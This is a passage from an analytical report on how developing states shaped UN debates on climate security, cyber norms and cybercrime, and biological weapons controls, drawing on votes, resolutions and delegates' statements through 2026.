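Niger had a more immediate reason than the islands to involve the Council. Its president, Mohamed Bazoum, chaired an open debate on 9 December 2021, summarised in the United Nations' *People, Countries Impacted by Climate Change Also Vulnerable to Terrorist Recruitment, Violence*. He said that climate change in the Sahel and around Lake Chad drove people into fierce competition for scarce resources, and that armed groups then recruited among the young. The chair of the African Union Commission made the same connection, and Guterres noted that eight of the 15 countries most exposed to climate risks hosted a UN peacekeeping or political mission. Bazoum also wanted more outside help against the armed groups.

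Niger and Ireland put their draft resolution to a vote four days later. It would have been the first devoted specifically to climate-related security risk. They asked the Secretary-General to make that risk "a central component" of UN conflict prevention and to cover it in his regular reports on missions. They also wanted a separate report within two years on the risks in places already on the Council's agenda, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Peacekeepers would have received training on climate-related security risk within existing budgets, the Indian news site The Wire reported. None of these requests would have obliged a government to cut emissions or pay anything.

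Twelve members voted for the draft, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed. It had 113 co-sponsors, according to Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021). At least 54 of them must have belonged to the G77, because at most 59 countries outside the group could have signed. Of the six G77 members on the Council, not counting China, Kenya, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tunisia and Viet Nam voted for the draft, and only India voted against it.

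The three states that withheld support made different arguments. The table lists what they told the Council on 9 and 13 December, drawn mostly from the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*.

| State | Frame | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (against) | Scientists contest the effect of climate variability on violence | The Council does not work by consensus or reflect developing countries' interests; the UNFCCC includes them all | Rich countries owe $1 trillion in climate finance, and a security debate obscures their failure to pay |
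| Russia (against) | The link to terrorism is unclear, and the draft distracts from the real causes of conflict | The UNFCCC and other UN bodies should handle the subject | UN political staff would have to draw conclusions about climate; the Sahel needs direct assistance |
| China (abstained) | Climate change can affect peace, but food shortages and unfair distribution of resources matter more | The Council can discuss climate when it deals with a particular country | The draft offered no emission cuts or capacity-building, and gave rich countries a new excuse |

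India's evidence against framing climate change as a security threat was sound but limited. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, concluded in its next report, in February 2022, that climate's influence on conflict is weak compared with other social and economic factors. Niger and Ireland's argument was compatible with that finding, because they claimed that climate change makes existing conflicts worse in countries that already host UN missions. Climate could be a secondary factor worldwide and still matter a great deal around Lake Chad.

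In 2007 Egypt had objected to framing climate change as a security issue, but by 2021 it had dropped that objection and softened its accusation of bad faith. In the UN Security Council's *8923rd meeting* (2021), its delegate called climate change a threat multiplier and a driver of conflict, while insisting that the General Assembly and the climate treaties remained the places to deal with it. Egypt was due to host the next UNFCCC conference. The Philippines took a similar position. It described the link between climate and security as "a vital existential issue", but wanted the Council to stay out of matters before the UNFCCC and wanted all member states to help design any new mechanism.

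Kenya shared much of India's suspicion and refused to co-sponsor the draft but, unlike India, voted for it. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, thought it risky to pass such a text without broad agreement. He also said that African states had had to "swallow a bitter pill" at the UNFCCC conference in Glasgow the month before, when developed countries went back on commitments. Some of the Council members most eager for the resolution had supported that reversal, he said, and he wondered what had changed for them since.

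Researchers disagreed with the sponsors' tactics more than with their aims. *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published by NUPI, describes the draft's main purpose as symbolic: to give climate a fixed place on the agenda, as resolution 1325 had done for women, peace and security in 2000. The G77 had feared this in 2007 when it asked for no precedent, so the draft's modest list of requests was unlikely to reassure opponents. The commentary also notes that the two camps had mostly failed to address each other's arguments, and that Russia accepted a decision on climate cooperation in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in the same month as the veto. Contributors to a Middle East Institute discussion offered a less flattering explanation for the opposition: a worldwide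 assessment would draw attention to the emissions of the larger developing countries. India would answer that its emissions per person are well below the world average.

### Would the Council have undercut the climate treaties?

India, China and the G77 all warned that Council action would weaken the UNFCCC. The worry has some legal basis, because Article 103 of the Charter gives duties under the Charter, including the duty to carry out Council decisions, priority over duties under other treaties. In theory the Council could order countries to cut emissions without regard to who had caused the warming or who could pay for the cuts. Unlike the permanent members, India, Brazil and Egypt could not veto an order that hurt them.

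Nobody proposed such an order in 2021. The sponsors wanted reports, analysis and training, none of which could displace a treaty obligation. Mexico, which voted in favour, pointed out that the draft acknowledged the UNFCCC's central role. Opponents objected to where the draft might lead in ten or twenty years. One can't refute that argument with the draft's text, but the years of Council debate before and since offer some evidence.

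The Security Council's climate debates, which began in 2007, did not prevent governments from adopting the Paris Agreement in 2015, under which nearly all of them set their own emission targets. Rich countries failed to provide the $100 billion a year in climate finance that they had promised by 2020, but that failure built up during a decade in which the Council went seven years without a formal climate debate, so it is hard to blame the Council for it. Security has also become a theme in talks under the UN climate treaty, the UNFCCC. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, governments launched a declaration on climate, relief, recovery and peace, and Climate Diplomacy's *Climate Security at UNFCCC COPs* describes how conflict has only recently gained prominence at these conferences. The UNFCCC seems to have taken up security without losing its focus on climate change.

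The accusation that rich countries talk about climate security instead of paying is better founded. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Council in November 2025 that people in severely conflict-affected countries received $2 each in climate finance between 2014 and 2021, against $162 in more stable ones, according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. Some of the gap exists because donors find it difficult to spend money in a war zone, and there is no sign that Council debates widened it. But the countries used as the main example in the case for Council action were getting very little of the help that India said mattered most.

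### What the Council did without a resolution

The Council had been including climate in its decisions on particular countries for years before the veto. In 2017 it mentioned climate among the causes of instability around Lake Chad, and PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* refers to similar passages on other African countries and Iraq. In 2018 the UN also set up the Climate Security Mechanism, a small joint team that helps missions with analysis and early warning, and in 2020 a climate security adviser joined the mission in Somalia. Climate now features in 11 missions, according to DIIS's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief based on work by Helene Maria Kyed and Justine Chambers. China recommended this case-by-case approach when it abstained, and again in November 2025. The Council has thus accepted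 country-specific wording, which creates no general mandate, even though it would not pass a general resolution.

There is much better evidence of what the UN has done about climate security than of whether it worked. The Climate Security Mechanism Joint Steering Committee (2026) called the mechanism's combined approach to these risks feasible and effective, but the governments on the committee steer the mechanism and are hardly neutral judges. Counting mandates shows only what the Council told missions to do. To find out whether an adviser prevented a clash between herders and farmers, a researcher would need a comparable district without an adviser, which is seldom available in a war. The mission in Mali, whose mandate had included climate since 2018, left in 2023 because the military government demanded it. Two coups did far more to decide the mission's fate than the climate language in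 its mandate.

The main opponent of the agenda has changed too. The United States supported the 2021 draft, and in December 2024 it was among the 14 current and incoming members that renewed a set of joint pledges on climate, peace and security in the Permanent Mission of Malta's *Letter dated 30 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Malta* (2024). Guyana, Mozambique, Panama and Sierra Leone also renewed the pledges. The United States was not among the nine signatories that spoke on West Africa and the Sahel in 2025 in the Permanent Mission of Slovenia's *Joint statement by the signatories of the Joint Pledges*.

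Sierra Leone used its presidency of the Council to hold a debate on 6 November 2025, at which the American delegate said the Council should go "back to basics". Russia repeated that the links between climate and conflict lacked scientific backing. Panama called the security risk a reality rather than a matter of ideology, and Somalia asked for finance and early warning systems. Pakistan accused India of weaponising shared water by suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers between them. Such accusations give India a reason to prefer discussing the environment outside the Council.

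Kyed and Chambers consider the Trump administration a bigger obstacle than China, and advise Denmark, an elected member for 2025 and 2026, not to try for another general resolution. They suggest talking about floods, droughts and food shortages where the phrase "climate change" would meet resistance. Denmark devoted the signature event of its August 2026 presidency to food crises, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Programme of Work for August 2026* (2026). The pledge signatories were still appearing together to discuss particular countries in February 2026, when they spoke to the press about Libya.

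### The route through the court

In 2019, while the Council was debating its mandate, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began lobbying island governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu's government adopted the idea in 2021. Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates* describes the 18 months of diplomacy that followed. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion, which explains the law but does not bind anyone. The resolution passed by consensus, with more than 130 co-sponsors. The Assembly asked what states are obliged to do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm.

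The request to the International Court of Justice avoided the objections that had defeated the 2021 draft resolution. The islands presented climate change as a question of legal duty and harm, without mentioning emergency powers. Every UN member could vote on the request and argue before the Court, and 96 states took part. The Council could have issued an order against India, whereas a finding about responsibility for past emissions would fall most heavily on the rich countries that India wanted to hold to account.

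The Court found unanimously on 23 July 2025 that countries have a duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they fail. Several large emitters, including India, had urged the judges not to go beyond the climate treaties, but the judges held that general international law also applies. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) explains that a state in breach may have to stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, and that a country that loses its territory to the sea does not necessarily lose its statehood.

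Developing states divided again when Vanuatu asked the General Assembly to endorse the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. The negotiations took eleven rounds, according to the campaigners Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg (2026), and Saudi Arabia was among the countries that proposed late amendments. Its delegate wanted to confine climate duties strictly to the existing treaties, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). The Assembly rejected the amendments and adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The resolution had 63 co-sponsors, according to Kouchakji's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* (2026). IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) lists the eight opponents, which included the United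 States, Russia and four G77 members (Iran, Liberia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen). China, which had abstained in the Security Council in 2021, voted in favour. India, Nigeria and Qatar abstained, according to The Wire's *India abstains on Vanuatu-led UN climate resolution*.

India was still dissatisfied in the General Assembly, the forum that the G77 had asked for in 2007. In her explanation of the vote, Gahlot (2026), in *Adoption of the Resolution on the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, complained that the resolution never used the term "climate finance". She also argued that the Assembly was turning a non-binding opinion into something close to an obligation, and that India's duties arise only from what the UNFCCC agrees. Much of India's objection in 2021 must therefore have concerned money and emission rules rather than the Council itself. India also has a practical reason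 to prefer the UNFCCC, because a large country can hold out for better terms where decisions need consensus, but can be outvoted in the Assembly. Gahlot added that India had refrained from voting against the resolution because of its sympathy for the Pacific islands.

To win broad support, the islands accepted a weak follow-up process. The Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028. Climate Rights International's *Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026) criticises this arrangement for ruling out any assessment of whether particular states have complied.

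The islands have obtained most of what they wanted on one point, the legal status of countries that lose their land. In 2007 Papua New Guinea asked the Security Council to consider the sovereignty and legal rights of such countries. On 24 September 2026 world leaders approved the first UN declaration on sea level rise (Anderson, 2026, *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*). *UN approves resolution on dealing with rising sea levels* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they unanimously affirmed that these countries keep their statehood and maritime zones.

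## How did developing states reshape the UN talks on cyber security?

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's systems. Developing states have argued much less over whether these are a security matter than they did over whether climate change is one. Some have suffered badly from such attacks. In May 2022 Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after a criminal group called Conti locked the computers of public institutions, including the finance ministry. Pakistan's mission in Geneva told the First Committee that cyber weapons were cheap, anonymous and "immensely perilous". Developing states have mainly disputed who writes the rules, and whether the rules bring poorer countries help or give stronger ones grounds to retaliate.

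The Security Council has also played a small part. Tikk recounts in *Cyber arms control and resilience* that Russia, wary of American doctrines of information warfare, took the subject to the First Committee in 1998. The talks therefore started in a body where every state has a vote. The Council held its first formal debate on cyber security in June 2021 and adopted nothing.

### The expert groups

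The General Assembly first gave the talks to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts. For each group, the Secretary-General picked between 15 and 25 governments, and each sent an expert. The experts met in private and reported only if they all agreed. The five permanent members of the Security Council had a seat in every group, while other countries took turns.

The first group met in 2004 and could not agree on a report. The next three groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The 2013 report established that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. For example, a state should not damage another's power grid or other critical infrastructure, should not knowingly let attackers use its territory,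 and should respond when a country under attack asks for help.

Twenty governments wrote the 2015 norms, including those of developing countries such as Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan. The other 173 UN members could only accept the finished text or object to it afterwards, much as with a list drawn up by a suppliers' club.

### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth group had 25 members and a harder task, which was to spell out how international law applies. It collapsed in June 2017 over paragraph 34 of the draft report, which covered three bodies of law:

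- *Self-defence*, under Article 51 of the Charter, lets a state use force if an armed attack occurs.
- *Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling a server in another country, but that a state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. They must not involve force.
- *International humanitarian law*, or the law of armed conflict, limits what fighters may do once a war has begun, whoever started it. It forbids attacks on hospitals, for example.

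Cuba's expert said in a declaration at the final session that some governments wanted to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". Cuba feared that a state claiming to be the victim of a cyber attack would use the paragraph to justify sanctions or even military action. CCDCOE's *Back to Square One*, a commentary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reports that Russia and China also opposed the language. Cuba's Ministry of Communications later asked for a "clear opposition to the militarization of cyberspace" and for a ban on using these technologies as a pretext for war.

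The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied in a statement published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute. She argued that the law gives states binding standards that can "reduce the risk of conflict by creating stable expectations" of how they may respond to an incident. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) was harsher, calling the refusal irresponsible because no international lawyer could deny that the three bodies of law apply.

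Markoff's reply is strongest on the law of armed conflict. That law binds both sides of a war that is already happening, so leaving it out of a UN report would not make any war less likely, and might make one worse for civilians. The rules on self-defence and countermeasures limit states but also permit them to act, and that permission is worth more to a state that can use it. Few governments have the skill and intelligence to trace an intrusion to its source. Cuba could hardly test the evidence if the United States accused it of an attack, and could not respond in kind if it were the victim. In its 2011 cyber strategy, the United States had already reserved the right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace with military force.

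Still, Cuba's objection did not remove the right of self-defence, which is in the UN Charter whether or not the 25 experts mention it. The United States would rely on that right anyway. The draft's conditions might have constrained the retaliation that Cuba feared.

It is unclear how many developing states shared the fear. Botswana, Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Senegal also had experts in the group, but it met behind closed doors and left no record of who would have signed. Its German chair, Karsten Geier, told the First Committee that October only that there was no consensus, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

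### Two rival resolutions

In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to all 193 UN members, and the United States proposed another small group of experts, with consultations for the other members. The General Assembly adopted both proposals.

| | Resolution 73/27 | Resolution 73/266 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Russia | United States |
| Body created | Open-ended working group, for all members | Group of Governmental Experts, for 25 |
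| First Committee, 8 November 2018 | 109 for, 45 against, 16 abstaining | 139 for, 11 against, 18 abstaining |
| General Assembly, December 2018 | 119 for, 46 against, 14 abstaining | 138 for, 12 against, 16 abstaining |

The committee figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018). The final figures come from the Assembly's voting records on the Russian text and on its *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018).

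In the committee, 81 states voted for both drafts, though Mozambique later said it had meant to abstain on the American one. Nearly all of the 81 were developing states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi, Samoa and Sierra Leone also co-sponsored both drafts. All the votes against the Russian draft came from Western states and their close partners, and none came from members of the Group of 77. The eleven votes against the American draft came from Russia, China and nine other states, including Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela.

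The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups* records how delegates explained their votes. Indonesia thought that the two proposed groups could complement each other, and Singapore called them compatible. Bangladesh hoped that the failure to agree on one text would remain an exception. The Philippines, which also voted for both texts, asked Russia and the United States to work together so that the groups did not duplicate each other. Egypt, which backed only the Russian text, wanted to stop "going around in circles".

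Russia chose an effective argument, calling the American proposal an "exclusive club", according to Grigsby's *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms*. It did not mention that it had helped to block the previous expert group's report. Russia also dropped language from a code of conduct that it had promoted with China and that critics considered a threat to free expression. Some disputed wording survived, including a passage from a 1981 resolution on the duty of states to abstain from "hostile propaganda". Russia's text won 119 votes, while China's resolution on peaceful uses got 78 three years later. The Russian text probably did better because it gave each government that voted for it a seat in the talks.

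The double vote was also the safest choice for a small country, since it avoided offending either power and kept both forums open. The 81 votes are therefore better evidence of a wish to take part than of any view on the law. Grigsby, who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that only the countries with the largest missions in New York would have the staff to follow two groups at once.

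### What the open working group changed

The first open working group met from 2019 and adopted a report by consensus in March 2021. The report reaffirmed the eleven norms that 20 governments had written in 2015, so all UN members had now agreed to them. For most developing states, then, the complaint about being excluded from the earlier talks was genuine, since they accepted the same rules once they were included.

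Developing states made capacity-building a central demand in the open group, whereas the experts had treated it as one item among several. The 2021 report set out principles for it, including that the receiving country should decide what it needs and that help should be politically neutral. Capacity-building mattered because a government that cannot see what is happening on its networks can do little to follow a norm of stopping attacks from its territory. Algeria had also extended the older complaint about dual-use export controls to these technologies, according to United Nations coverage of the First Committee in 2018.

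The open group reached agreement partly by leaving things out of its 2021 report, including the law of armed conflict. The last expert group, which worked in parallel under the American resolution, mentioned that law two months later and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This responded to Cuba, which had no seat in that group. Russia and China had seats and accepted the sentence. The smaller group therefore settled the harder legal question, at least on paper, while the open group won wider support for the norms.

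Russia won a vote for a second open group even before the first had finished. Its chair, the Singaporean ambassador Burhan Gafoor, told the First Committee that it held 11 substantive sessions between 2021 and 2025, according to the United Nations' transcript. It adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. By then it had produced the following:

- *Norms.* Members reaffirmed the eleven norms and left open whether to add others. They could not settle a checklist of practical steps for carrying the norms out.
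- *A directory of contact points.* Since May 2024 each government has been able to name a diplomat and a technical specialist. A country that sees an attack coming from a foreign network can look up whom to call, which it could not always do before. More than 100 states have joined.
- *Capacity-building.* The UN held a global roundtable in May 2024, and the group agreed to set up an online portal to match requests with offers of help. Members discussed a voluntary UN fund but did not decide on it.
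- *A permanent body.* Members agreed on a successor with no end date, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the first permanent mechanism for the subject at the UN.

Developing states also helped shape the last item. Russia had wanted to continue with open working groups until it could get a treaty. In 2020 France and Egypt proposed a standing programme of action instead, to put the existing norms into practice. Egypt had voted against the American text two years earlier, which suggests that it had objected to the small group rather than to Western ideas as such. The 2025 agreement adopted the permanent form that one camp wanted and the consensus among all members that both wanted.

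Several rich governments also funded a fellowship, begun in 2020, that paid for women diplomats from developing countries to attend the sessions. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, a July 2026 analysis, finds that speeches became more evenly distributed among countries during the second group. The open format broadened participation, but on funding, developing states obtained only principles, a portal and a promise of further talks.

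### Africa's common position on the law

In early 2024, while the working group was in session, the African Union adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Nearly all of its 55 members had little part in writing the earlier legal texts. Mohamed Helal, an Egyptian law professor who sits on the Union's legal commission, led the drafting.

The African position is most distinctive on sovereignty. It holds that a state breaks the law whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without authorisation, even if it does no damage. Britain holds that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for such an entry to break. The African rule would make a great deal of ordinary electronic spying unlawful, which explains why countries with large intelligence services are reluctant to accept it. It would also protect governments that cannot detect or prove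 damage, because they would only need to show that somebody had got in.

The African governments took a position closer to Markoff's than to Cuba's on the question that caused the 2017 group to fail. They accepted that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during a war, and that a cyber operation can count as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional attack. Egypt and Zimbabwe, which had voted with Cuba against the American resolution, were party to this position as members of the African Union.

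Like other bloc texts, the common position may hide disagreement among the African Union's members, but it commits them to specific legal claims, which few G77 statements on technology do. It also shows that developing states can accept a security framing and use it for their own purposes, in this case to widen the protection of weaker countries.

### The permanent mechanism in 2026

The General Assembly endorsed the new body, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism, in December 2025. It works in five-year cycles, as Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) explains. Each year, members hold a week-long plenary, where they decide by consensus, and spend another week in two informal thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on capacity-building. A review conference at the end of each cycle can change how the body works but doesn't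 decide whether it continues.

Members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair in March 2026, and disputes began within minutes, mainly over who would appoint the diplomats who lead the thematic groups. López offered to choose two for each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Russia, Iran, China, Cuba, Nicaragua and Belarus wanted all members to approve the names by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia added that developed countries should not get half the posts, since they make up less than a fifth of the UN.

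Many developing states did not take up Russia's argument, although it should have appealed to them. Egypt, Malaysia, Nigeria and Senegal supported López. Egypt and Senegal said that delay would hurt developing countries most, because they were the ones waiting for practical work to begin. Developing countries had wanted an inclusive body in 2018 and now had one, and Russia's demand would have let any single government veto its staffing.

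Funding came up again, with many delegations, mostly from developing countries, urging the mechanism to start the voluntary fund. On the bigger question of new rules, a large group that included Chile, India, Sudan and Vanuatu wanted to concentrate on carrying out what states had already agreed. Only China stressed that developing the rules further was equally important. Pakistan had argued a few years earlier for new norms to fill the gaps in existing law, so developing states are not unanimous on this either.

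By the end of the first full plenary, held from 20 to 24 July, members had adopted the agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. López had named Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity-building. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records that Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the method. In the discussion of threats, Tonga described a ransomware attack from 2023, the Pacific Islands Forum was among those worried about undersea cables, and Brazil was among the delegations that said AI makes attacks easier to mount.

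Of the 92 organisations that applied to attend, including private companies, universities and campaign groups, 50 were excluded because at least one government objected. Objectors did not have to give a reason. EU Cyber Direct points out that many of those excluded run or defend the networks under discussion. It also warns that a permanent body will make unequal resources matter more, because a country that cannot keep up will fall further behind with each cycle. In July, delegations asked for interpretation and for a timetable that would let them follow both thematic groups. Their requests reflect, on a smaller scale, the problem Grigsby foresaw in 2018.

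The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. So far the mechanism has an agenda, a chair and group leaders, but it has not produced results that ministries in developing states could use.

### The convention against cybercrime

Besides these talks on what states do to each other, the UN held a negotiation on crimes by individuals and gangs. It went through the General Assembly's committee on social and human rights questions and produced a binding treaty.

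Russia wanted this treaty most. The Budapest Convention of 2001 already covered cybercrime, but the Council of Europe had drafted it, and Russia had always refused to join. Countries outside Europe can join only by invitation and on terms that others wrote. Russia argued for a universal treaty under the UN. Developing states had a practical interest too, because the emails and account records their police need are often on American companies' servers, and requests for them can take many months.

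In November 2018 the committee passed a Russian resolution on cybercrime by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) found that the countries it classed as favouring an open internet had all voted no. A year later the Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a treaty. The 79 in favour were a minority of the UN's members and far fewer than had backed the open working group. The Western states that had opposed the treaty then joined the negotiations in order to limit it.

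Developing states had some success in reshaping the talks. Russia had proposed a long list of crimes, many of them about online speech, but the final convention mainly covers hacking and other attacks on computer systems, fraud, and the sexual exploitation of children. It also sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and creates a 24-hour contact network, as CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* describes. An Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, chaired the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024.

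Human rights organisations and many technology companies opposed the convention to the end. Their main objection is that its rules on sharing evidence extend well beyond the crimes it lists. Governments can ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, its police could ask a neighbouring country for the account details of someone who posted such an insult, and ask it to keep the request secret. The neighbour may refuse, for example if it believes the case is about political opinions. The protection therefore depends on the government that receives the request, and is weakest where two repressive governments cooperate. Critics also complain that the convention leaves safeguards on surveillance largely to national law and does little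 to protect researchers who break into systems to find their flaws.

Many developing states opposed weakening the convention's human rights safeguards. In the last days of the talks, Iran called a vote on deleting a clause that bars states from using the convention to suppress human rights. The proposal lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, and at least 40 of the 102 votes against it must have come from developing countries. The clause has limits, since a government that jails its critics will not call this suppression. But the vote is evidence against the idea that the treaty simply gave authoritarian states what they wanted.

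Viet Nam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. The choice of host drew further criticism because Viet Nam imprisons people for what they write online. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed, according to the United Nations' legal office. The United States did not, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record, an American cyber security news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty. The number of signatories had risen only to 75 when the Vietnamese newspaper Dai Bieu Nhan Dan reported on the treaty in 2026.

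The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Qatar ratified it first. Azerbaijan followed on 15 April 2026, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Viet Nam was third, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Ratification usually takes years, so three in the first six months is little indication of the treaty's prospects.

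Meanwhile developing states have kept joining the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Benin, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Fiji, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Tunisia have all joined since late 2023, and another 13 states hold invitations to join. A police force that needs records from an American company this year gains more from the Budapest Convention than from the newer treaty, because the United States belongs to the first and has not signed the second.

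## Why have biological risks divided richer and poorer states?

In the cyber talks, developing states mostly wanted to be included, and accepted the existing rules once they were. In biology they have tried to change the rules, often over the objections of richer states. Governments have argued about germ weapons since the 1970s, genetically modified crops since the 1990s and virus samples since 2007. Many developing states have asked for tighter controls in one of these disputes and looser controls in another.

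### Germ weapons and the exporters

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I bars its parties, now nearly every country, from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The drafters based the ban on purpose because the equipment, such as steel fermenters for growing bacteria, has both peaceful and military uses.

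Articles III and X of the Biological Weapons Convention can place conflicting duties on exporters. Article III forbids parties to transfer the items the convention bans to anyone, or to help any state make them. Article X commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering each other's development. If a public vaccine institute in a developing country orders a fermenter from Germany, Germany may break Article III by selling it if the institute is a front for a weapons programme, or Article X by refusing if the institute is genuine. The convention has no inspectors who could check whether the institute is genuine.

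The suppliers therefore decide for themselves, and many of them coordinate through the Australia Group. Australia first convened the group in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Some of the ingredients had come from Western companies. The group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Its control lists cover pathogens, toxins and equipment, including fermenters of 20 litres or more. Members tell each other when they refuse an export, as the nuclear suppliers do. Argentina and India are the only members that also belong to the G77.

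Non-Aligned states complain that a closed group is restricting trade between countries that have all renounced biological weapons, and they want all the convention's members to review refusals. The suppliers answer that licensing is how they carry out Article III. Because refusals are confidential here too, neither side can back its case with numbers. Iran, the most persistent complainant, is also one of the countries that the United States has accused of seeking biological weapons.

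### The inspection protocol of 2001

Without inspections, the Soviet Union had been able to run a very large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing the convention. In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add verification, meaning checks on whether states comply. The chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages in March 2001. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept randomly chosen visits, and open their sites at short notice if another party accused them of a violation. The draft also provided for scientific cooperation under Article X.

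The Non-Aligned Movement wanted stricter inspections, including of its own members' laboratories. It had long asked for a binding agreement that treated all parties alike. A country with a clean inspection record would also have had a better claim to buy fermenters, much as Non-Aligned states in the nuclear treaty say that accepting full safeguards should be enough to buy nuclear technology. But some of the movement's members, including Iran and Pakistan, disliked Tóth's draft, partly because it left the Australia Group's export controls in place.

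The United States ended the negotiation. On 25 July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said no amendment could fix its approach. He argued that the protocol would not catch violators, would expose defence work and commercial secrets, and would endanger export controls. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Washington's European allies had been ready to accept the draft.

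Mahley was right that germ weapons are hard to detect. A small plant can make them, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before a visitor arrives. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given its inspectors, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had produced germ weapons. The inspectors made progress by studying Iraq's trade. It had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. Checks that compared a country's declarations with its suppliers' records might have worked better than visits alone, but suppliers and buyers would have had to cooperate, and they were quarrelling over Articles III and X. Mahley's third argument, the American fear that the draft would weaken the Australia Group, is less convincing because Iran complained that it would not.

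### The talks since 2022

Verification did not return to the agenda until December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance, verification and cooperation under Article X. The group's mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations. In practice, negotiators have put most of their effort into two smaller mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and the other to organise cooperation and assistance. Developing states care most about the second and have made clear that they expect the two to advance together.

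The group hoped to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in February and August 2026 under a Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of August.

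The long-running dispute over exports also continued. Diplomats from India and Norway led the discussion of "unilateral coercive measures", the Non-Aligned term for sanctions and similar restrictions. Delegates accepted a paragraph on restricting transfers after India and Norway rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but one sub-paragraph remained unresolved. India could mediate because it has been on both sides of the export dispute, having joined the Australia Group in 2018. On another topic, the United States and Iran both asked for more time.

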